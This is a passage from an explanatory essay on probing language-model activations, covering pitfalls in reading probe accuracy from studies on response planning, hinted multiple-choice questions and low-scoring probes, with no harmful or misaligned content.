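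In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on activations at the end of the prompt to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, which animal a story would feature, or which option the model would choose after an explanation. They treated any non-trivial prediction as showing that the model plans its response. By that rule, predicting a long answer would count as evidence of planning even if the network had only detected a kind of question that reliably leads to long answers.

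They also found that accuracy for the animal was high at the start of the story, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, followed by local writing and then renewed planning. But the last readings came from just before the animal's name, where the upcoming mention would be enough to raise accuracy.

Hints are another possible source of confusion. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one option, such as a remark that an expert favours A. At the end of the reasoning, probes for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time. Accuracy remained high even when the model had chosen a different option. In one setting with Qwen, accuracy fell from 99% at the start of the reasoning to near chance in the middle, then rose to 95% at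 the end.

If a model usually follows hints, a probe trained on its answers could score well by learning to read the hinted option. It would fail whenever the model did not follow the hint. Scoring those questions separately is a simple check for this, much like scoring the error subset.

### What a low score shows

A low score shows that this probe, at this position, doesn't predict the model's answers well, which could have many causes besides an undecided model. Linear probes on DeepSeek-R1 scored 31.9%, which would have looked like good evidence that the activations didn't contain the answer if nobody had tried attention pooling on them. The answer may also be at another token or layer, the training set may be too small, or the model's answers may vary so much between runs that no probe could do better.

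Sometimes the probe hasn't learned anything. In the comparison that Han and colleagues had to abandon, only 2 of 12 probes for the next mention improved on their training data. They chose not to calculate accuracies for the probes that didn't improve, which seems right. The training loss is worth checking before interpreting any low score, because a probe that can't fit its own training questions provides little evidence about the model.

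Making a probe larger doesn't necessarily help it predict answers to new questions. On the puzzles, Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size to predict the model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 96%, but only because the larger probes memorised more. Accuracy on new questions stayed between 16% and 19%, around chance.

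A low score is more informative if the probe is also tested with an artificial signal added. At the end of MMLU prompts, one probe correctly predicted the model's eventual option 26.6% of the time, slightly below the 27.6% achieved by always guessing the most common option. With a code for the option added at a tenth of full strength, the same probe was correct 88% of the time. A signal of that kind and strength was therefore almost certainly absent originally, though the model could still have encoded its answer in a form the probe couldn't read.
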